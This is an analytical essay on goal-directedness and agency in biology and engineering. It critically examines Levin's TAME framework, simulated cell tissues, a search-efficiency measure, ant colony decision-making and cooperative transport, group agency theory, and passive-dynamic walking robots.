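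On this account, the larger system influences its parts by changing which of their options are easiest. Levin gives the example of someone who locks the fridge in the evening and puts the keys somewhere inconvenient. At midnight the person cares more about food than health, but is too lazy to fetch the keys. Levin suggests that stress signals may work similarly in an embryo. If an organ starts to form in the wrong place, its cells may release signals that raise the stress of the surrounding cells. The surrounding cells can lower their own stress by moving aside, so they help correct the body's shape without having any information about it.

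Levin compares agents by their cognitive light cones. An agent's cone is the extent in space and time of the largest goal it can pursue. A bacterium's is tiny, since it follows local gradients and has very little memory. A rat's is larger, but a rat can't care about what will happen in the next town in two months. A person can work to affect what happens to the planet after they die. Seeing a distant star doesn't enlarge the cone, because it measures goals, not senses.

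This measure has the same difficulties as goal attribution, because someone has to settle which goal a tissue has before drawing its cone. If the goal of flatworm tissue is a complete worm, the cone covers a whole body and the weeks that regrowth takes. If each wound merely runs a two-state switch, the cone covers a wound and a few days.

Levin also argues that agents pursue goals in spaces other than physical space. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, define a space as a collection of states with some measure of the distance between them. The possible shapes of a body form one space, and the possible patterns of gene activity form another. A regenerating worm moves through the space of shapes towards its usual form, much as an animal crosses a field towards food. This idea is useful because experimenters can look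 for persistence and plasticity in any space where they can push a system away from a state and see whether it returns. But anything that changes, including a rusting nail, follows a path through some space of states, so a path alone is not evidence of navigation.

For Levin, intelligent navigation includes the ability to move away from a goal temporarily in order to reach it, as a dog does when it goes round a fence. The slime mould that escaped the U-shaped trap did this in a dish, where the direction away from the food was clear. Whether a route between patterns of gene activity counts as a detour depends on how researchers measure the distance between those patterns.

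A clearer test is to block the usual route. Chis-Ciure and Levin mention such a test in the flatworms that regrow their heads in barium. A gene for an ion channel called TRPMα becomes active in the new heads, and blocking TRPM channels removes the worms' resistance to barium, so they evidently had no alternative ready.

### A rule for attributing agency

TAME holds that researchers should determine how much agency a system has by experiment, trying different ways of dealing with it to see which gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. Levin arranges systems along an "axis of persuadability". To change what a clock does, someone has to rebuild its mechanism, but to change what a thermostat does, they only have to change the set point. An animal responds to rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. The further along the axis a system is, the less anyone needs to know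 about its workings to change its behaviour.

Levin presents this as a variant of Dennett's intentional stance, and it can count against an attribution as well as for one. For example, he denies that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because thermodynamics already predicts what the thermos does and a theory of its knowledge wouldn't help anyone build a better thermos.

Levin also rejects Morgan's canon, which tells scientists to avoid crediting a system with mental capacities when a simpler explanation will do. Underestimating a system can lead scientists to overlook ways of changing it. For example, a biologist who assumes that a network of interacting genes can be changed only by altering the genes will never try to train one. Computer models of such networks show simple kinds of learning, including learning by association, and Levin suggests that doctors might exploit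 this by giving drugs in timed pulses. This prediction is useful because experiments on living cells could show it to be wrong.

The rule is harder to apply when a plainer description would have worked as well. In the flatworm experiments, a remembered shape or just an electrical switch at the wound could explain equally well why the drugs change the number of heads. TAME itself says researchers can explore its hypotheses about bioelectric networks without accepting that minds are everywhere. The experiments therefore support attributing agency only where doing so predicts something the plainer description doesn't.

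Suggesting a good experiment is even weaker support for an idea. Columbus sailed west because he thought the Earth was much smaller than it is, and his discovery did not make him right about its size. Likewise, fruitful research can't settle whether a tissue literally has a goal. Levin could accept this, since he regards attributions of agency as relative to an observer and open to revision.

### Simulated cells that build a flag

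If large goals grow out of small ones, evolution must be able to produce one from the other. Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023), in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, tried to reproduce this step in a computer model. The cells sit on a grid and need energy to stay alive. Each contains the same small neural network, which controls what the cell passes to its neighbours. A cell is red, white or blue depending on whether its level of one substance is low, medium or high. All the cells start blue, and the tissue has to form three stripes like those of the French flag, a standard problem in developmental biology. Cells can also pass on a signal that the researchers call stress. It has no built-in effect on colour, so the cells that evolve may or may not use it.

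The researchers ran 250 generations of 350 individuals each, and selected for the share of cells with the right colour during 100 steps of development. Across 20 runs, the evolved tissues matched 94.4 per cent of the pattern on average. When the researchers turned two columns of the red stripe white at step 110, the tissue restored them within ten steps, though a few stray blue cells appeared in the white stripe. The researchers had never selected for repair. When they turned the whole red stripe white, the tissue did not recover and was dead by step 200. Tissues also seemed to do worse when they started from a random mixture of colours. The tissues were therefore persistent against small disturbances but had limited plasticity.

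During both development and repair, stress rose while the pattern was wrong and fell as the tissue corrected it. But Pio-Lopez and colleagues chose to analyse a tissue in which stress had evolved to guide the cells, so their example shows that stress can coordinate a tissue but not that it usually will.

The tissue's goal probably did not emerge from the goals of its cells, because the researchers supplied the flag. At every step, the program gives each cell energy in proportion to how well its stripe matches the flag. Each cell also receives a measure of how far the size of its own patch of colour is from a third of the tissue, the correct size for a stripe. The cells did evolve ways to cooperate to produce the flag, and that is a real result.

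Researchers could test where an evolved tissue's goal is located by changing the reward to favour a flag with different stripes. If the tissue built the new flag without evolving further, the reward would set the goal. If it kept building the old flag, the goal would be in the cells' networks.

The simulated tissues also rearranged themselves suddenly after long stable periods. Pio-Lopez and colleagues looked for sudden changes like these in real flatworms that a drug had left headless, and reported very similar late changes.

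### Simulated faces that fall apart

Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2025) used a related model in *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness* to argue that bodies age because their cells have no goal left after development. The target is a smiling face on a 16 by 16 grid of cells, and selection is based on the first 35 steps. Each cell detects only its own state and those of its neighbours, not its age or how good the face is. This avoids the main weakness of the flag model.

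The researchers then let 50 copies of a successful tissue run for 1,500 steps. The round outline of the face survived, but many tissues lost one or both eyes after several hundred steps, and some lost the mouth. The researchers conclude that a body without a goal decays even if no damage accumulates.

The simulation doesn't quite show this, because random noise disturbed every cell at every step of these runs. The noise level was constant, but its effects could still build up. When the researchers started from zero noise and increased it steadily, the face collapsed at around step 400, so the tissue is sensitive to noise. Running the simulation without noise would show whether the eyes disappear anyway.

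The phrase "loss of goal-directedness" also suggests that the tissue once had the goal of maintaining a face. Selection rewarded each early step with a complete face, but it penalised steps in which no cell changed, and nothing after step 35 affected the score. The cells followed the same rule at step 1,000 as at step 10. It may be more accurate to say that they never evolved the goal of maintaining a face. This resembles an older explanation of ageing, in which selection favours traits that help the young to reproduce, even if those traits cause harm later.

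The researchers were able to bring the eyes back. Resetting all the cells of a damaged organ to their starting states helped only briefly. Resetting only the cells of the wrong type worked much better, and when they included the cells around the eyes, an average of five or six resets kept the face stable. Pio-Lopez and colleagues also measured how well a cell's past states predict its next one, and found high values where the eyes used to be. They take this as a sign that the tissue remembers its lost organs. But anyone who resets only the wrong cells must already know what the face should look like, and evolution had set the cells' starting states along with their networks. Some of the information needed to rebuild the eyes therefore came from outside the aged tissue.

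### Measuring how much searching an organism saves

Chis-Ciure and Levin hope to make these disputes more tractable by measuring intelligence. They begin with the account of human problem-solving by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described a problem as a set of possible states and a set of moves between them. They add the moves that are physically impossible, a way of valuing states, and the number of steps the system looks ahead. Their measure, search efficiency, compares an organism with a random searcher that faces the same space and the same costs:

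K = log₁₀(cost of a random search ÷ cost to the organism)

A score of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each extra point means a tenfold saving, so a 200-fold saving scores about 2.3.

Their first case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. They estimate that a random walk would take L²/D, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, where L is the distance and D measures how quickly undirected cells spread out. They put the amoeba's actual time at 100 seconds, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30. They acknowledge that another common formula, L²/2D, would lower K to between 1.88 and 2.00.

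The estimate of how long the amoeba takes makes a bigger difference to K. Chis-Ciure and Levin also report that the cell extends a projection of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. Even if each projection carried the cell forward by its full length, the journey would take about 500 seconds, and K would fall to between 1.5 and 1.6.

The score depends on the distance as well. A cell that moves straight to the food at speed v takes L/v, so

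K = log₁₀(Lv/D)

Moving the food ten times further away therefore adds one point to K, provided that the cell can still follow the signal. The cell is no cleverer, although Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K corrects for the difficulty of the task. Physicists call Lv/D the Péclet number and use it for anything a current carries. A sugar molecule carried one centimetre by water flowing at a millimetre per second would score about 4.3, far more than the amoeba. A defender could reply that the measure doesn't apply to a sugar molecule because it has no policy and values no states, but then K applies only to systems that somebody has already judged to be agents.

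The second case is the flatworms in barium, which score about 21. Chis-Ciure and Levin start with the roughly 2,700 genes whose activity differed in the recovered heads, and suppose that resistance requires changing the right ten. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.

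The number ten is an assumption. Chis-Ciure and Levin call it very conservative, but almost the whole score depends on it. If everything else stays the same, other numbers give these scores:

| Genes that must change | K |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 43.7 |

If two genes were enough, the worms would do barely better than chance. The score also depends on how many genes there are to choose from. Choosing ten from the 132 in Kapsetaki and colleagues' later comparison gives a score of about 8.

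Fields and Levin suggest that the worms' cells may treat barium as a familiar kind of problem and respond with a single set of changes, rather than choosing genes individually. If so, most of the search took place through natural selection in earlier generations, and using K attributes the resulting reduction in search to the individual worm.

The figures for how far ahead each organism looks are also questionable, because they are based on how long a process takes, and a process can be slow without anticipating anything. Chis-Ciure and Levin give the amoeba a horizon of one step, based on the third of a second that the signal takes to diffuse across the cell. They give the worm about 22,000 steps, based on the six hours that its stem cells spend in one phase of the division cycle.

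Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as its random baseline, and they see it as a strength that researchers must state their assumptions to use the measure. K could work well for comparing amoebae with and without a particular receptor on the same task, but then the baseline cancels out and the difference in K depends only on the ratio of the two times. When the tasks differ, as they do for the amoeba and the flatworm, the gap between 2 and 21 mostly reflects how the researchers defined the two search spaces.

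### Objections to basal cognition

Fred Adams thinks that the field stretches words such as "learning" and "memory" beyond their proper meaning. In Chis-Ciure and Levin's summary, he holds that genuine cognition requires representations that are about something, that can be wrong, and that present their object under a particular aspect. For example, a person can hope to see the morning star without hoping to see the evening star, although both are Venus.

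They reply that cryptic flatworms already have such representations in a basic form. The worm has one head, but on their view its voltage pattern represents the two heads it will grow if cut. However, most cryptic worms grow only one head after the next cut, which weakens this reply.

Carrie Figdor objects that the field ignores evolutionary history. She argues that biologists identify a function partly by the lineage in which it evolved and the structures that carry it out, so they can't extend the term "memory" from a rat's brain to a flatworm's tissue just because the two do something similar. For example, an engineer can study bird wings and insect wings as sources of lift, but they evolved separately, and knowing how one develops may be a poor guide to the other.

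Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that attributing cognition to a system is a claim about which research tools work on it, and that experiments must show whether they do. This defends the engineer's use of the word, but not the expectation that the two systems work alike inside. A better reply could draw on TAME, where Levin notes that many components of brains are older than neurons. Some of the similarity between nerves and other tissues may therefore come from shared ancestry, which is the kind of evidence Figdor asks for.

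The most direct challenge to the evidence is a 2021 review of experiments on associative learning by Loy and colleagues. They found that the evidence from single-celled organisms such as *E. coli*, *Paramecium* and *Physarum* has clear limitations, and that some of the results have not replicated. Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that the experiments are difficult, and add that there is no clear boundary between simple learning and cognition. Even if they are right about the boundary, that would not make the unreplicated results more reliable. The objection weakens claims about goals less, because a bacterium can climb a gradient without associative learning. But TAME lists associative memories among the basic marks of a self, so single cells may have only some of those marks.

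### Is agency a research programme?

Most biologists would agree that living things are goal-directed, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), but they disagree about what this means. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, criticise the view that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find no evidence that thinking in terms of agency could advance experimental research. They argue that feedback mechanisms that evolved by selection and operate at several scales explain the same phenomena better. They also warn that explaining an outcome by a goal is circular if the outcome is the only evidence of the goal.

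The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, replies that agency is a phenomenon to be explained, not a rival explanation. People accept the word "photosynthesis" even though it refers to molecules absorbing light and transferring electrons. He compares goals to hunger. Hunger is certainly adaptive, but knowing that doesn't tell us how a body produces it or what a hungry animal will do. Natural selection explains why hares flee from foxes, but not which way a particular hare will turn. Ball concedes that some supporters of agency have claimed too much for it.

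This is a good answer to the claim that selection makes talk of goals redundant. It is less convincing as a defence of a research programme, because the theory Ball wants, of how organisms set goals and choose between them, has yet to be developed.

One of Ball's own examples also shows how easily people see a chase where there is none. Phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, can't swim, so they drift at random until they bump into a bacterium and attach to it. A phage's search would therefore score 0 on Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure. Yet Ball says that a phage pursues its prey as a fox pursues a hare, using simpler feedback between sensing and movement.

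The charge of circularity has an answer in some cases. Researchers can see a cryptic flatworm's altered voltage pattern before they cut it, so the pattern gives some evidence about the worm's future shape that doesn't depend on the outcome. An explanation that cites the pattern isn't circular, whether or not anyone calls the pattern a goal.

### When a goal explanation is worth using

In a 2026 *BioScience* paper, Bourrat and Barron take a middle position. They first ask whether something is a candidate for having goals, and only then whether explaining it by a goal is useful. TAME's rule treats these as one question. Bourrat and Barron argue that a goal explanation can be shorter than a step-by-step account, need less computation, and suggest hypotheses about how something works. But it can also leave out critical details and lead researchers to the wrong conclusion.

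Describing tissue as having a goal is useful in flatworm regeneration. The short description "the worm grows until its usual shape is complete" covers almost every cut that experimenters have tried, and it prompts biologists to ask what makes the growth stop. But such descriptions can also omit causes. Saying that "the tissue has lost its goal" in the simulated faces leaves out the noise in every step and the fact that selection ignored everything after step 35. Pio-Lopez and colleagues infer from their model that reversing ageing may require giving tissue a new goal, but if the noise is what destroys the eyes, reducing it might work just as well.

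## Ant colonies that choose better than their ants

An ant colony chooses a nest, and a single worker will too if an experimenter puts her in the same position. Researchers can therefore measure how much the colony adds to what one ant can do. That comparison is hard to make in a flatworm, because a biologist can't give one cell the job of rebuilding a worm.

### How a colony picks a nest

*Temnothorax* ants live in hollow acorns, rotten twigs and cracks in rock. These nests are fragile, and when one breaks the colony has to move. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes the steps. Scouts inspect possible sites. A scout that finds a suitable one returns and leads a single nestmate to it, which biologists call a tandem run. The recruit inspects the site for herself and may then fetch another ant. Once the number of ants at the site reaches a quorum,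 scouts switch from leading nestmates to carrying them and the brood, which is much faster.

Better sites gain ants sooner. Pratt (2005), in *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*, found that a scout waits before she recruits, and that the wait is shorter for a better site. Since recruits become recruiters, this small difference grows like compound interest. If the number of ants at a site grows at rate r from a single scout, it reaches a quorum of Q ants after a time

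T = ln Q / r

Suppose the quorum is 16 ants, and each site starts with one ant. The number of ants doubles every 20 minutes at a good site and every 30 minutes at a poor one. The good site reaches the quorum after 80 minutes, when the poor site has only about six ants.

A colony can choose the better of two sites without any ant comparing them. A University of Bristol team tagged the ants in colonies that could choose between a poor nest nearby and a good one nine times further away. The colonies moved to the good nest, although few of their ants had compared the two. The team proposed that each ant follows a threshold rule: she accepts a nest if it is good enough for her and otherwise keeps searching. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* argues that such a rule can account for the colony's choices. The colony as a whole does compare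 sites, since Pratt's colonies rejected a mediocre site when the alternative was good but accepted one of the same design when the alternative was worse.

### Choosing with a decoy

Adding an option that nobody wants often changes people's choice between two others. A shopper who can't decide between a cheap, basic camera and an expensive, good one may lean towards the good one after seeing a third that costs just as much but does less. Economists call this irrational, because the shopper has learned nothing new about the first two cameras from the third.

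In 2009 Susan Edwards and Pratt ran the same test on 26 ant colonies. *Temnothorax* prefer nests with dark interiors and small entrances, so the researchers offered one nest with a darker interior and one with a smaller entrance. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, the colonies split about equally between them. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest that resembled one of the pair but was even brighter inside. The decoys had no effect, but with only 26 colonies, an even split has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small shift.

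Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave the problem to both isolated workers and whole colonies. The lone ants' preference between the two nests depended on which decoy they had encountered, but the colonies' preference did not.

The threshold rule explains how a colony's preference between two nests can stay the same when a decoy is added. If an ant visits nests at random, remembers nothing between visits, and accepts nest A with probability a and nest B with probability b, she is a/b times as likely to settle in A as in B. The decoy may attract a few ants, but its probability of being accepted doesn't affect this ratio.

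A lone ant doesn't behave this way, because she does remember. In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) explain that an ant without memory should usually settle after fewer visits when two nests are available, since she has more chances to find one she will accept. Their lone ants took longer with two nests than with one, as if they were comparing them. Colonies were faster with two nests, as they would be if the decision time depended only on whichever nest was chosen first. If a colony were equally likely to need 60 or 120 minutes for either nest, it would take 90 minutes on average with one nest available. With two, it would need 120 minutes only when both were slow, so the average would fall to 75.

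Lone ants also choose worse when they have many options. They usually pick the better of two nests, but their choices become closer to random when they face four good nests and four poor ones. Colonies choose equally well in both cases, because each ant inspects only a few sites.

Spreading a decision over many parts doesn't always make it consistent. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that the slime mould *Physarum*, which also has no central controller, changes its preference between two foods when a third is added, and that *Temnothorax* colonies avoid this only in some situations.

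### Where the lone ant wins

In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki et al. (2013) offered ants a dark nest and another whose brightness the researchers could adjust. When the two nests were nearly alike, colonies were more likely than lone ants to pick the darker one. When the difference was large, lone ants did better. On the easiest choices, lone ants were right 90 per cent of the time and colonies 80 per cent, according to Yong's *Madness of Crowds* (2013).

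Recruitment amplifies small differences in quality, but it also amplifies chance differences in when scouts find each site. With the doubling times above, the poor site wins if scouts find it more than 40 minutes before the good one. The ants at the poor site may never learn that a better nest exists. A larger difference in quality makes this mistake rarer, because support for the poor site grows more slowly, but a lone ant that visits both nests hardly ever makes the mistake.

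Colonies seem to use their time more sensibly than lone ants. When two nests are similar, choosing the worse one does little harm, so a long deliberation wastes time. In *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants*, colonies took less time when the nests were more alike, while lone ants took longer, as people do with similar options.

### Eighty ants and a T-shaped load

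A lone ant can choose a nest, though not always well, but groups of longhorn crazy ants (*Paratrechina longicornis*) can do things that hardly any single ant manages. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people the same puzzle at different sizes, which was to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The T fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and the obvious first move, pushing its long end into the first slit, is wrong.

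Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) tested ants alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80, and people alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. The ants pulled the load because it smelled of food. Some groups of people wore masks and sunglasses and were not allowed to speak or gesture, so that, like the ants, they could communicate only by pulling.

Very few lone ants solved the puzzle, according to Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, which quotes the study at length. Small groups solved it about half the time and large groups every time, given enough attempts. Lone people solved it in under 13 attempts about 60 per cent of the time. Groups of people who could talk did so about 75 per cent of the time, and silent groups only about 17 per cent. People did better than ants on average, and only the best ant groups beat the worst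 human solvers.

Dreyer and colleagues explain the ants' improvement with a simulation in which each ant follows a simple rule. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest. After about ten seconds she starts to pull whichever way the load is already moving, and she does this more strongly in a larger group. When one ant changes direction, a seventh of the pull changes in a group of seven, but so little changes in a group of 80 that the load keeps going. It slides along a wall until it reaches an opening, while a small group wanders and gets stuck in dead ends.

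Dreyer and colleagues call this a short-term memory held by the group. The current direction of motion is stored in the alignment of the ants' pulls. Felton (2024), in *Watch Ants Outsmart Humans In The Piano Movers Puzzle*, quotes their comparison with a magnet, in which many small spins line up. Ants keep letting go and others take their places, so the direction can outlast any particular ant's time on the load. This persistence isn't ordinary momentum, since at this size friction stops a load almost as soon as the pulling stops. The memory contains no record of where the load has been, and it would be lost if the ants stopped pulling together.

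A simulation can closely match the performance of the large groups of ants without giving any simulated ant a plan or a picture of the maze. The Weizmann Institute release therefore claims too much when it describes these groups as acting in a "calculated and strategic manner".

The silent people also went along with a movement once it started, but this made them perform worse. They had their own ideas about the puzzle, and the study suggests that they gave these up for the move they expected others to favour, which was usually the obvious and wrong one. A group of able people can therefore choose worse than its members would alone, depending on how it combines their views.

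### Three voters and two premises

This problem of combining views is central to *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They hold that a group is an agent if it meets the same conditions as any other agent. It must have representations of how things are, motivations about how they should be, and the ability to act on both. It must also keep these attitudes reasonably consistent, because nothing can act sensibly on both a belief and its denial.

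Voting can make this difficult even when every member is consistent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share a house. They agree that they should move if the house is unsafe and they can afford to leave, and should otherwise stay.

| | The house is unsafe | We can afford to leave | We should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

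Each row but the last makes sense. The majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them.

The housemates can vote on the premises and accept the conclusion that follows, in which case they move although two of the three think they shouldn't. Or they can stay and, to be consistent, reject a premise that two of the three accept. Either way, the group holds a view that most of its members reject.

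A stricter voting rule would avoid the contradiction. If every verdict needed more than two thirds of the votes, fewer than a third of the members could disagree with each one. The dissenters on three contradictory verdicts would then add up to less than the whole group, so at least one member would have to accept all three, which no consistent person does. But in the house, no proposition gets more than two thirds of the votes either way, so the group would have no view on any of them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of verdicts if it treats all members alike and decides every proposition in the same way, from the votes on that proposition alone.

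List and Pettit conclude that to act as an agent, a group must sometimes depart from its members' views on a particular question. This is also why they take group agents seriously, since an observer can't infer the group's view on moving from the members' views on moving alone. Someone who knew all the votes and the voting procedure could still work it out. List and Pettit accept that the members' views determine the group's view, but only when taken together.

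### Watson on wholes and parts

List and Pettit start from members who have beliefs, but Richard Watson, in an essay in *Biological Theory*, wants a measure that also works for cells and much simpler things. He asks how much more agency a whole has than its parts, without drawing a line between agents and other systems. He measures this by how well the whole resolves conflicts between the parts that no part can settle alone, which he calls frustrations.

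A small example shows why this can be hard. Four parts can each point left or right. Parts 1 and 2 are closely linked, and so are parts 3 and 4, so a disagreement within either pair costs 3. A disagreement between parts from different pairs costs 1. At the start, the first pair points left and the second points right:

| Arrangement of parts 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Left, left, right, right | 4 |
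| Left, left, left, right | 5 |
| Left, left, left, left | 0 |

If each part turns only when turning lowers the total disagreement, no part turns. Part 3 would remove two small disagreements by turning but create a large one with part 4. The total stays at 4, like a marble stuck in a hollow halfway down a hill, because it can reach 0 only by first rising to 5. Watson calls accepting a short-term loss for a later gain "delayed gratification", and he thinks goal-directed behaviour requires it.

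He adds that the competence belongs to the whole only if the whole gained it through experience, by changes in the relations between its parts. If an engineer built a device that always took the right detour, the credit would belong to the engineer. Watson models this kind of learning with a network that settles into one arrangement after another as occasional shocks dislodge it. Each time it settles, the connections between parts in compatible states grow slightly stronger. Over time, the network builds up a record of which states go together, even though no part or outside trainer gives the whole a score.

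### Which tests the ants pass

A *Temnothorax* colony meets List and Pettit's basic conditions in a minimal sense. The number of ants at each site represents how good that site is, and the colony prefers dark nests with small entrances and acts on that preference by moving. Its preferences are also more consistent than a lone ant's.

But a simple mechanism is enough to produce this consistency. If every nest has its own rate of recruitment, the nests fall into a single order, so the colony can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, just as three people in a circle can't each be taller than the next. The housemates' problem arises because their questions are logically connected, and nobody has shown that a colony has to deal with connected questions. It is also unclear whether a colony overrules its members. The ants that the decoy misled were alone, and Sasaki and colleagues caution that workers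 rarely decide in isolation and did not evolve to do so. In a colony, most ants see too few nests to be misled this way.

Watson's measure suits the crazy ants better. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) describes ants carrying a load that is blocked by an obstacle. Some ants keep pulling towards the nest while others pull the way the load is already going, and the load starts to swing from side to side. The swings carry it around the obstacle, though they bring it no nearer to the nest. This would not happen if every ant knew where the nest was and the load followed their average pull, so the conflict between the ants helps to solve the problem. This conflict is milder than the one between mouse genes, because the ants respond to different things but would benefit from the same outcome.

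The same species clears a path for its loads. In one experiment in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, the researchers filled a corridor one centimetre wide with 70 to 75 beads, and the ants had to remove most of them before a large piece of food could pass. Clearing also delays a gain, because an ant dragging a bead away is not bringing food home. Danielle Mersch, a biologist who worked on the study, said in Discover's *Crazy Ants Lead the Way for Swarm Intelligence* that no ant has to understand the purpose of the clearing for it to happen.

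In a later study of crazy ants in mazes, which Popular Science reports, Ofer Feinerman's group found that simulated gravity could solve the easy mazes, as if someone had tilted and shaken the maze until the load fell out. An apparent detour in an easy maze is therefore not evidence that the group can delay gratification. The model failed on the harder mazes until the researchers added features of the way ants pull, such as a force that moves to a different point on the load every few seconds. Larger groups of ants also had their greatest advantage on the harder mazes, so these are a better place to look for agency in the group.

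A physicist's description of the group may predict the load's path very well, but that is not evidence that the group has a goal. *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) treats the load and its carriers as "a single effective agent", which in physics means a particle that pushes itself along. The newly attached ants matter more to the question of a goal, because they bring information about the direction of the nest. If an experimenter misled only these ants about where the nest was and the load followed them, they would be setting the goal, and the other ants would supply the persistence.

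The crazy ants do worst on Watson's condition about experience. Feinerman says they appear to use the same rules in every maze, so their skill seems to have come from evolution rather than from anything the group learned. Their pulls store a direction, which is a change in the relations between the ants, but it helps only with the load they are moving.

House-hunting colonies do learn. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which Sasaki and Pratt made 26 colonies choose between nests that differed only in entrance size. Beforehand, 10 of these colonies preferred a nest with a small entrance to one with a dark interior, and afterwards 17 did. Another 28 colonies had to choose by darkness alone, and the number that preferred the dark nest rose from 16 to 19, which could easily be chance. The first result suggests that experience can change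 what a colony looks for. Each ant may now give more weight to entrance size, or the ants may recruit one another differently. Testing the experienced ants one at a time would help to distinguish these explanations, and only a change in recruitment would meet Watson's condition.

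## Robot swarms and machines built from living cells

Biologists have to infer the rules a crazy ant follows from what the ants do, but engineers know what they put into each part of a machine, which makes it easier to find out where the machine's goal is set. One of the simplest machines that seem to have a goal is a pair of legs that walks down a slope with no motor, sensor or controller.

### Legs that walk downhill by themselves

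*Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2004) traces these passive-dynamic walkers back to toys from 1888 or earlier. In the late 1980s the aeronautical engineer Tad McGeer built a version with knees that walked in a strikingly human way. It had four legs in two pairs, to stop it falling sideways. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes a walker that needed only two legs. In practice, such machines need a slope of about 2 to 10 degrees. Gravity supplies the energy, and the walker loses most of it when its feet hit the ground.

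These losses also steady the walker's pace. Suppose that every step has the same length. Let E be the walker's kinetic energy just after a foot lands, G the energy it gains by descending during one step, and c the fraction of kinetic energy that survives a landing. Then after the next landing the energy is

E′ = c(E + G)

The energy stops changing at cG/(1 − c), and each step multiplies any departure from that value by c. Bonsignorio, Barletta and colleagues calculate in *Softness is Something You also Need! Why Compliance Helps Control* (2026) that c is about 0.68 in a simple model whose legs are each 17 degrees from the vertical at landing. If a push changes the walker's energy without toppling it, about 85 per cent of that change is gone after five steps.

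The walker persists only in the way a marble in a bowl does, because no part of it compares its speed with a target. On a steeper slope, it gains more energy per step and settles at a higher speed.

*Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots, from Cornell, Delft and MIT, that use small power sources to walk on level ground. The Cornell robot runs on 68 lines of code. When one foot lands, the other ankle pushes off, and the hips swing freely.

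To compare walkers of different sizes, engineers divide the energy used by weight times distance. For an unpowered walker, this ratio equals the height lost per metre travelled, which is about 0.035 on a 2-degree slope. The Cornell robot weighs 12.7 kilograms and uses 11 watts at 0.4 metres per second, so its ratio is 11/(12.7 × 9.8 × 0.4), or about 0.2. The table also gives the ratio for mechanical work alone. The figures for Asimo, a Honda robot that controls all its joint angles at all times, are estimates.

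| Walker | All energy | Mechanical work only |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | at least 0.02 |
| Asimo | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The Delft robot wastes energy by reducing the pressure of its gas supply, and the MIT robot carries a powerful computer. A good body reduces the work of walking, but a robot's total energy use also depends on the equipment it carries.

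The Cornell robot is also much less versatile than Asimo, which can turn, stop and climb stairs. The Cornell robot can only walk forwards, and even at its best only about 30 per cent of launches succeeded, because someone had to start it with the right motion. The MIT robot can steer, and it learned to control its ankles in about ten minutes. The researchers trained it to match the gait its own body produced when it walked down a ramp without power. That gait became a goal only when the researchers wrote it into the learning rule.

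### How much the body contributes

Roboticists call the body's share of control morphological computation. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, define it as the contribution that the body and its surroundings make to behaviour and that nobody can assign to a controller. One of their measures, apart from a scaling factor, is

I(W′; W | A)

Here W is the present state of the body and its surroundings, W′ is their state a moment later, and A is the command to the motors. The measure is how much knowing W reduces our uncertainty about W′ when we already know A. Suppose a leg has four equally likely positions. If each command sends the leg to a particular position regardless of where it starts, the measure is zero. If the leg instead moves to the next position in a fixed cycle regardless of the command, the measure is two bits.

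Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping*, applied this measure to simulated hoppers that all reached the same height. A hopper with realistic muscle scored 7.2 bits, and one with an electric motor scored 5.0. A muscle's force depends on its length and speed, so the force can change without a new command.

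However, the motor-driven hopper scored highest in the air, where only gravity acts on it. A thrown stone would also score well, because its current position and speed predict the next ones and it receives no commands. The measure shows how much behaviour depends on something other than commands, but not whether that something helps reach a goal.

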